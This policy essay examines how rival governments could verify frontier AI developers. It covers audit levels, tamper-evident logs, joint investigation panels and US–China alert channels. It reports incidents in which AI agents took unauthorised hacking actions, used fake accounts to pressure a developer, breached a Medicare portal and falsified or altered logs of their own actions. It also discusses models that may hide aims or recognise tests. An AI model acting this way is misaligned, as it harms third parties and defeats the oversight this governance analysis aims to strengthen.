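*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more regular system, in which independent auditors would check a developer's claims against non-public information. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Four AI Assurance Levels would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

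Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more internal access, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company's risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

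An ASL describes a model's safeguards, whereas an AAL describes how good the evidence is, so a model with strict safeguards might have had only a superficial audit. METR's October review, based on one document, was at best AAL-1. Its November investigation had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and internal data, but covered only one question about the company.

A rival government worries most about deception, so it would want something close to AAL-4. Even that might not be enough, because the levels rate how far an auditor can trust the company, not how far a foreign government can trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards. This could reassure American investors and insurers, but Beijing would have little reason to accept an auditor held to standards that Washington had approved. Brundage and colleagues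 would also let companies give full reports to their boards and some regulators while publishing redacted versions, so foreign governments would see only the redacted versions.

Findings about an AI developer also go out of date faster than findings about a laboratory. WHO visits a smallpox laboratory about every two years, and most of what it finds will still be true a month later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. They therefore want continuous automated checks, as well as new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Several of them work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain if audits become normal.

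### What behavioural tests can't establish

Most outside testing of AI is behavioural, meaning that testers give a model tasks and study what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and policies now expect such tests to verify more than they can. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't show that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that hides its aim during the test produces the same record as a model without one. A pass is almost equally likely in both cases, so it gives the tester almost no evidence about whether the model has a hidden aim.

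Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access that 21 laws and policy documents seem to assume and the access that outside evaluators normally get. They think special access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's duties on powerful models. They rate California's 2025 law on frontier AI worse because it requires developers to address catastrophic risks but omits the outside safety assessments included in an earlier bill. A company can comply with the California law without anyone proving that its models lack hidden aims. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement, since the laws rarely specify a level of access.

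An incident from 2026 shows that the problem is practical. The UK institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They could not settle the disagreement even though both had the test records.

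Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine models' internal workings. They cite an experiment in which a linear probe, a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But researchers must build a probe from known examples of deception, so it may miss kinds they haven't thought of. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

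The argument against behavioural evidence holds for a model that can always tell a test from real use and never fails to hide its aims. Defenders of such evidence can reply that today's models may not be that capable, since Mythos 5 misbehaved in front of a government tester. A model with a hidden aim would have to conceal it across many different tests and in ordinary work, so a long clean record is some evidence that it has none, though this evidence gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

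Developers' safety cases also rest on more than their models' good behaviour. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that monitoring and restricted computing environments would probably limit the harm if one were misaligned. An outsider can test such safeguards without determining whether the model is misaligned. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks probing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this. For a foreign government, such tests are the closest thing in AI to an air-filter test, but they require access to the company's systems as well as to the model.

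### What the United States and China have agreed to share

The two governments have started to talk. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to set up an alert system for AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new restrictions because he wanted to keep the American lead.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for a regular dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Trump and Xi were to advance the plans in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

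Shared testing methods could be the start of a common standard, which biosafety had long before it had international inspections. An alert channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

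Each government would also choose what to report through the channel, and it could report only what it knew. Anthropic found one of its own incidents only on a second search. The announced plans would not let American or Chinese experts visit a developer in the other country.

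## What AI assurance would need to avoid the same outcome

Washington and Beijing are planning an alert channel through which one government could learn that something had gone wrong at a developer in the other country, but the channel would give it no way to find out what. Two accidents at OpenAI in 2026 are examples of what the channel might have to handle.

On 19 June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the responsible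 agency's inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Casar (2026), a letter from a US congressman to OpenAI's chief executive, about 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some faked records of their own actions and tried to alter the logs.

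Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI voluntarily told it about the breach. A government that found a rival country's AI agent in its power grid would probably assume the intrusion was deliberate.

### Covering activities

The BWC's Form A leaves out the rooms where the WIV studied coronaviruses, and AI rules that cover only released models would similarly miss unreleased ones. The Medicare agent was internal, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the July attack as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. An arrangement between states should therefore cover specific risky activities wherever they take place, such as training a frontier model, giving an unreleased model internet access, or testing its hacking skills.

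Many proposals start from computing power because inspectors can count chips, which makes them easier to police than activities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and accepts that frontier AI may be dangerous at a smaller scale. The Medicare agent's single run would have been far below that threshold. A sensible compromise is to use computing power to decide which developers the rules cover, and apply the rules to everything risky that those developers do. This would still miss a small group running a stolen or downloaded model.

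### A standard that a developer can fail

WHO's inspectors used no fixed pass mark when they judged that the CDC's smallpox laboratory met "international levels". That approach works when everyone trusts the inspectors. Rival countries need requirements for AI developers that are specific enough that assessors from both countries could look at the same evidence and agree that a developer had failed.

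Existing laws show how hard it is to write criteria for AI incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, tried them on ten cases and compared them with current law. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply it, a developer would have to work out which obligations those are and what a breach would look like in its data. California's law has much clearer thresholds, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, but they leave out a great deal. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

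Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of WHO's health regulations, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Their equivalent list for AI includes theft of weights, loss of control by the developer, and help with weapons of mass destruction. An agent's unauthorised entry into a foreign computer system also belongs on the list. OpenAI says the Medicare breach harmed nobody, so a rule that required reporting only when harm occurred might not have covered it.

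Rules for preventing accidents can be equally plain. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the company let the tests continue both times. If a rule had required developers to pause a test after such an alert until a person found the cause, OpenAI would have broken it.

Many AI researchers would object that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model safe, so a precise standard may be wrong. That is a good reason not to set a pass mark for a model's hidden aims, but a much weaker reason not to set one for alerts, access controls and record-keeping, which depend on ordinary security practice. Meeting such a security standard would show only that a developer was careful in these respects, so nobody should call its models "safe" on that basis.

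### Records from before the accident

The dispute over the WIV would have been easier to resolve with inspection reports from before the outbreak. AI developers produce far more records than laboratories do, but they don't necessarily keep them.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need. The most important item is a full log of the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. Investigators also need the exact version of the model and the software around it, any recent changes, and a record of what the agent's tools were doing at the time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to find the Medicare breach. It could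 still find the breach because it had kept the records of its own test runs, but a customer's agent might have left no records to search.

Keeping all the records for years would create a privacy problem and a target for spies. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage only for riskier uses, such as agents with access to people's accounts. The developer can also keep the records itself, as long as it can later prove it hasn't changed them.

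### Proving that nobody changed a record

The proof relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short "fingerprint". Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good modern function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

In a tamper-evident log, each new fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

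Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function, hₙ is the resulting fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. If someone alters entry 500, every fingerprint from the 500th onward changes. If a developer sends a foreign regulator the fingerprint for entry 1,000 in March and then rewrites an earlier entry in June, the log's fingerprint for entry 1,000 will no longer match the one the regulator has.

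Sending the fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment, which ties the developer to a record without revealing its contents. The developer should first mix a long random number into the record, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short entry and check the guess against the fingerprint. The method also works for a model's weights, a list of training data or a note of which version was in use on a given day. After an accident, the developer gives investigators the record and the random number, and they recompute the fingerprint to check that it matches.

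The cryptography is mature, but it protects a record only once it has been committed. The log will look intact even if an entry was false from the start or someone ran a model without logging it. The Hugging Face agents tried to alter logs, so the logging system also has to be out of agents' reach. It should send fingerprints of its records abroad every few minutes or hours, before an agent has had time to interfere.

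### Checking that the records are true and complete

Inspectors can test a developer's account of its training by rerunning random pieces of it and comparing the results. Suppose the developer has falsified a share f of the pieces, and a rerun always exposes a false one. The chance that k reruns expose at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the pieces are false, rerunning 60 of them at random will catch the developer about 95% of the time. If one in a thousand is false, the chance falls to about 6%. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a large deception, such as a disguised training run, but would almost never find one rogue agent among billions of runs. To find one, investigators need a lead, such as the exact time the victim's server received a command.

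Reruns also need a computer that both sides trust, because the developer won't hand over its code and data otherwise. Nobody has built one for this purpose. Baker and colleagues list other ways to find undeclared work, including devices that intercept data passing between chips and sensors that measure the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic without one of the hardest requirements, a processor that neither side suspects the other of rigging.

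Foreign officials could test a model inside a protected area of a chip. Both sides approve the testing software, the developer loads the model, and only the results come out, so the testers never see the weights. They can compare the model's fingerprint with one the developer committed to earlier, to check that the developer hasn't substituted a better-behaved model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect basic versions of this soon but doubt that existing chips could resist attack by a well-funded government.

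A guarded room would serve much of the same purpose. Inspectors could bring their tests to the developer's premises, watch its staff run them on disconnected computers and leave with an agreed sheet of results. They could read the logs for a particular night without seeing the training code. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

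| Method | What it could show | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs and commitments | Nobody changed a record after a given date | Yes, but not a way to guarantee that every chip's work gets logged |
| Visits and limited access to logs | How many chips a site has; what happened in a particular run | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower schemes | Work that nobody logged | Yes, but it is unclear how well they work against a determined state |
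| Testing inside protected chips | How a model behaves, without revealing its weights | Partly; probably not secure against a state |
| Reruns on a jointly trusted computer | Whether the declared training took place | No |
| Traffic and power monitors | Undeclared use of known chips | No |

Most AI verification methods that are ready to use require permission, and most of those that depend less on trust still need years of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, from search warrants to reviews of training code, and finds that some aren't ready to use.

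### Turning a private doubt into a question

When American cables in 2018 questioned whether the WIV had enough trained staff, no procedure obliged anyone in Wuhan to answer. Officials will have similar doubts about AI developers. Representative Casar asked OpenAI about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and he says that no OpenAI document has confirmed or denied them. If a member of Congress can't get an answer from an American company, a Chinese official has little chance of getting one.

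Each government could have the right to send the other's AI institute a few written questions a year, with a deadline for the reply and a short visit if the reply is inadequate. Each would also need a named duty officer in the other country to receive urgent warnings, so that they don't end up in a public inbox. The planned US–China channel doesn't yet provide for this. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one.

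Rivals would be tempted to use the questions for spying. A small, equal quota would limit this, because a government that used a question to spy might need that question later. Either government could also refuse to reveal trade secrets, as long as it answered the safety question some other way.

### Agreeing on the investigation in advance

WHO and China spent much of 2020 negotiating what the joint team could do, while potential evidence disappeared. Routine deletion or a software update could destroy evidence about an AI accident even faster.

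The Hugging Face attack got a quick outside investigation, but OpenAI set the terms. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI limited the scope to 7 to 13 July. Casar complains that the investigators couldn't examine what agents had done on message boards since May, or the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026) under the same title, METR says that OpenAI made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond those METR noted. Casar and METR may both be right, since a company that sets the scope has less need to redact.

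The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A treaty could grant this access in advance, require developers to preserve logs and model versions within hours of a complaint, and let investigators choose the period. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that countries can share incident categories, record formats and investigation procedures without having the same laws or accepting each other's safety approvals.

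The agreement should also state the purpose of the investigation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes reproducing an incident from gathering evidence that would satisfy a court. Finding the cause should come first, because engineers who expect a prosecution will say as little as possible.

A government that knows its own developer is guilty may break the agreement. No wording can prevent this, but the government would be breaking a specific promise with a specific deadline. Other governments could infer much more from that than from China's 2021 refusal of an audit it had never agreed to.

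### Assessors and evidence that both sides accept

Peter Daszak's past work with the WIV made the 2021 mission easy to dismiss. Casar made a similar complaint when he called OpenAI's investigators "hand-picked". The two governments could instead keep a standing list of specialists, remove those they distrust and draw each panel from the rest, with some members from other countries. Each government could also send observers, as VECTOR did to the CDC.

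Few people understand frontier models without having worked for a developer, taken its money or applied for a job there, so strict conflict-of-interest rules might exclude everyone qualified. But only part of the work requires that expertise. An expert in computer forensics can compare fingerprints and server logs. Panel members with ties to a developer can disclose them and advise without voting.

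A government that accuses another has obligations too. The United States did not share its intelligence data with SAGO or offer to open its own laboratories. Under an AI agreement, a government that blames a foreign AI agent for damaging a system should have to give the panel the malicious commands and server records, and let it examine the system. That government's own developers should face the same procedure when another country complains.

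The victim's logs are usually the best evidence, and sharing them or the damaged computer doesn't expose a secret source. Intelligence agencies will say that sharing other evidence exposes their sources, and sometimes it would, for example if the main evidence were an intercepted phone call. If a government can't share that evidence, the panel should leave it out of its findings, as SAGO did.

### Separating accidents from attacks

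The inspectors who visited Russian laboratories in the 1990s treated high containment as a warning sign. AI poses a similar problem, because an agent that breaks into a power grid during a badly run test may leave much the same traces as one controlled by a military hacker.

The panel should therefore establish which model was responsible, who gave it instructions and which safeguards failed, but should not rule on whether a government intended an attack. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications when they agreed on their AI channel. It would be reasonable to use the AI channel for accidents and the military channel for suspected attacks.

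The division can't be complete, because if the logs showed that the instructions came from an army unit, the panel could hardly pretend otherwise. A government running such an operation would keep the panel out from the start, so the arrangement would mainly help with real accidents. It would also help a government wrongly accused of an attack, if it let the panel in.

### One invented accident, with and without an arrangement

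Suppose that at 3 a.m. on 1 March the pumps at a water utility in country A shut down, leaving a town without running water for two days. Someone has used a maintenance account to change the pump settings. The commands came through a cloud service in country B, a rival of country A, and appear to have been issued by a well-known developer's AI agent.

In fact, the developer was testing an unreleased agent on a simulated water network. A fault let the agent reach the internet, where it found a real utility that resembled the simulation. Nobody in either country knows this yet.

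First suppose there is no arrangement. On 3 March officials in A write to the developer's public security address. Two days later a newspaper reports that A's government suspects an attack. B denies it and asks for evidence, which A refuses to release. The developer searches the records of its commercial products, finds nothing and truthfully says so. At the end of the month it deletes some of the cloud logs on schedule.

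In May a wider search turns up the test. The developer tells its government, which has denied everything for two months, and B eventually announces that there was an accident. Officials in A point out that the developer could have written the log last week. They ban the developer's products, and B retaliates. Other governments side with whichever country they already trusted.

Now suppose that A and B signed an agreement two years earlier. Developers in both countries send hourly log fingerprints to both governments, and the rules cover internal tests. On the morning of 1 March, A's duty officer calls B's and sends the commands with their exact times. B orders the developer to stop deleting records and preserve every model in use that night. The next day, the developer searches by time and finds the test run.

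A panel of two members from each country and two from elsewhere arrives on 5 March. It recomputes the fingerprints, and they match the ones A received on the night of the accident, before the developer had any reason to invent a story. The panel then examines the utility's computers in A. Back at the developer's office, it watches staff rerun the saved model 50 times in a copy of the test environment, with an imitation utility on a simulated internet. The agent attacks the imitation utility in 14 of them. On 25 March the panel publishes its findings that the agent caused the shutdown during a test, that nobody had told it to attack a real utility, and that staff had overlooked an alert 20 minutes earlier.

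A still has a real grievance and B still has an embarrassing accident to explain, but they are arguing about compensation and testing rules.

In the second version, the panel might instead find no matching entry in the logs. The agent might then have belonged to a customer or to a thief with a copy of the weights, or the developer might have run the test without logging it. Officials in A would remain suspicious, but they would know which explanations the panel had checked, and the panel could go on to interview staff and compare the site's power use with its logs.

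### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

The invented panel could rerun the accident by putting a saved model in the same situation hundreds of times and changing one detail at a time. No outbreak investigator can do this with, for example, the events of winter 2019 in Wuhan. The panel would need the exact model version, its settings and the surrounding software. Even then, websites will have changed, and the model may behave better if it recognises a test. Because reruns can only show what a model tends to do, the panel would also need the logs to establish what it did during the accident.

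Other differences make assurance harder. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found recurring doubts about the comparison. Software is harder to track than nuclear material, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies do much of the work, and governments don't agree on the risks. These doubts all apply to a comparison with laboratories too. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful for showing what won't work.

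Inspecting AI developers every two years probably wouldn't work, because their models change too quickly, so continuous logs matter more for AI than for a laboratory.

A government can't deliver what it promises about private AI developers without a law that compels them to cooperate. Governments run most BSL-4 laboratories themselves, but the leading American AI developers are private companies with a strong interest in disclosing little.

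Commercial secrecy is probably the most serious difference, because a full transcript of an agent's reasoning could help a competitor train its own model. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition and accusations of AI theft between the US and China. Investigators should see only the transcripts relevant to the accident, and only on the developer's premises. The developer will still lose some secrets, and its government has to decide whether it prefers that to leaving an accusation unresolved.

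The science of testing AI models is also less settled than that of biosafety. A biosafety inspector knows what a working air filter does and how to measure it. Scher and Thiergart warn that model testing is at such an early stage that even a perfectly secure test may be unable to measure important properties. An AI inspector could find that a developer had contained its agents and responded to its alerts, but not that the next model would be harmless.

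### Whether rivals would accept any of this

There is a good case that rival states wouldn't accept outside checks on their AI work. The visits in Russia collapsed, and China refused audits after COVID-19. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who studied the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will see any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead the same way. In their view, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted the same limits, and they see no comparable understanding about AI yet.

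Legal, commercial and sovereignty problems ended the visits in Russia, and better technology won't remove them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves these problems out and considers only whether the methods are technically feasible.

The sceptics are probably right about the full package, since it is hard to imagine Chinese assessors at OpenAI, or American ones at DeepSeek, in the next few years. But a duty officer, a short list of incidents to report and a promise to preserve records would cost little and reveal almost no secrets, and log fingerprints reveal even less. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as saying that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that protect sensitive details.

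A partial arrangement can also help countries outside the rivalry. Georgia's open day for treaty members informed other governments even though it didn't persuade Russia. Most governments have no frontier developer of their own, but American or Chinese AI agents could damage their systems. After the Medicare breach, Australia's prime minister ordered a forensic investigation and complained about the late notice, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). His government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could require any developer that sells in Australia to report such breaches within days, preserve its logs and deposit fingerprints with the regulator.

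A developer could leave Australia rather than follow its rule, but leaving would be much harder if the EU, Japan, India and Brazil had the same one. Governments accept American aviation safety ratings because their airlines want access to customers. Governments that adopt the rule would also have to avoid punishing developers for reporting incidents. If a developer that reported ten incidents lost customers to one that reported none, both would learn to stop looking for incidents.
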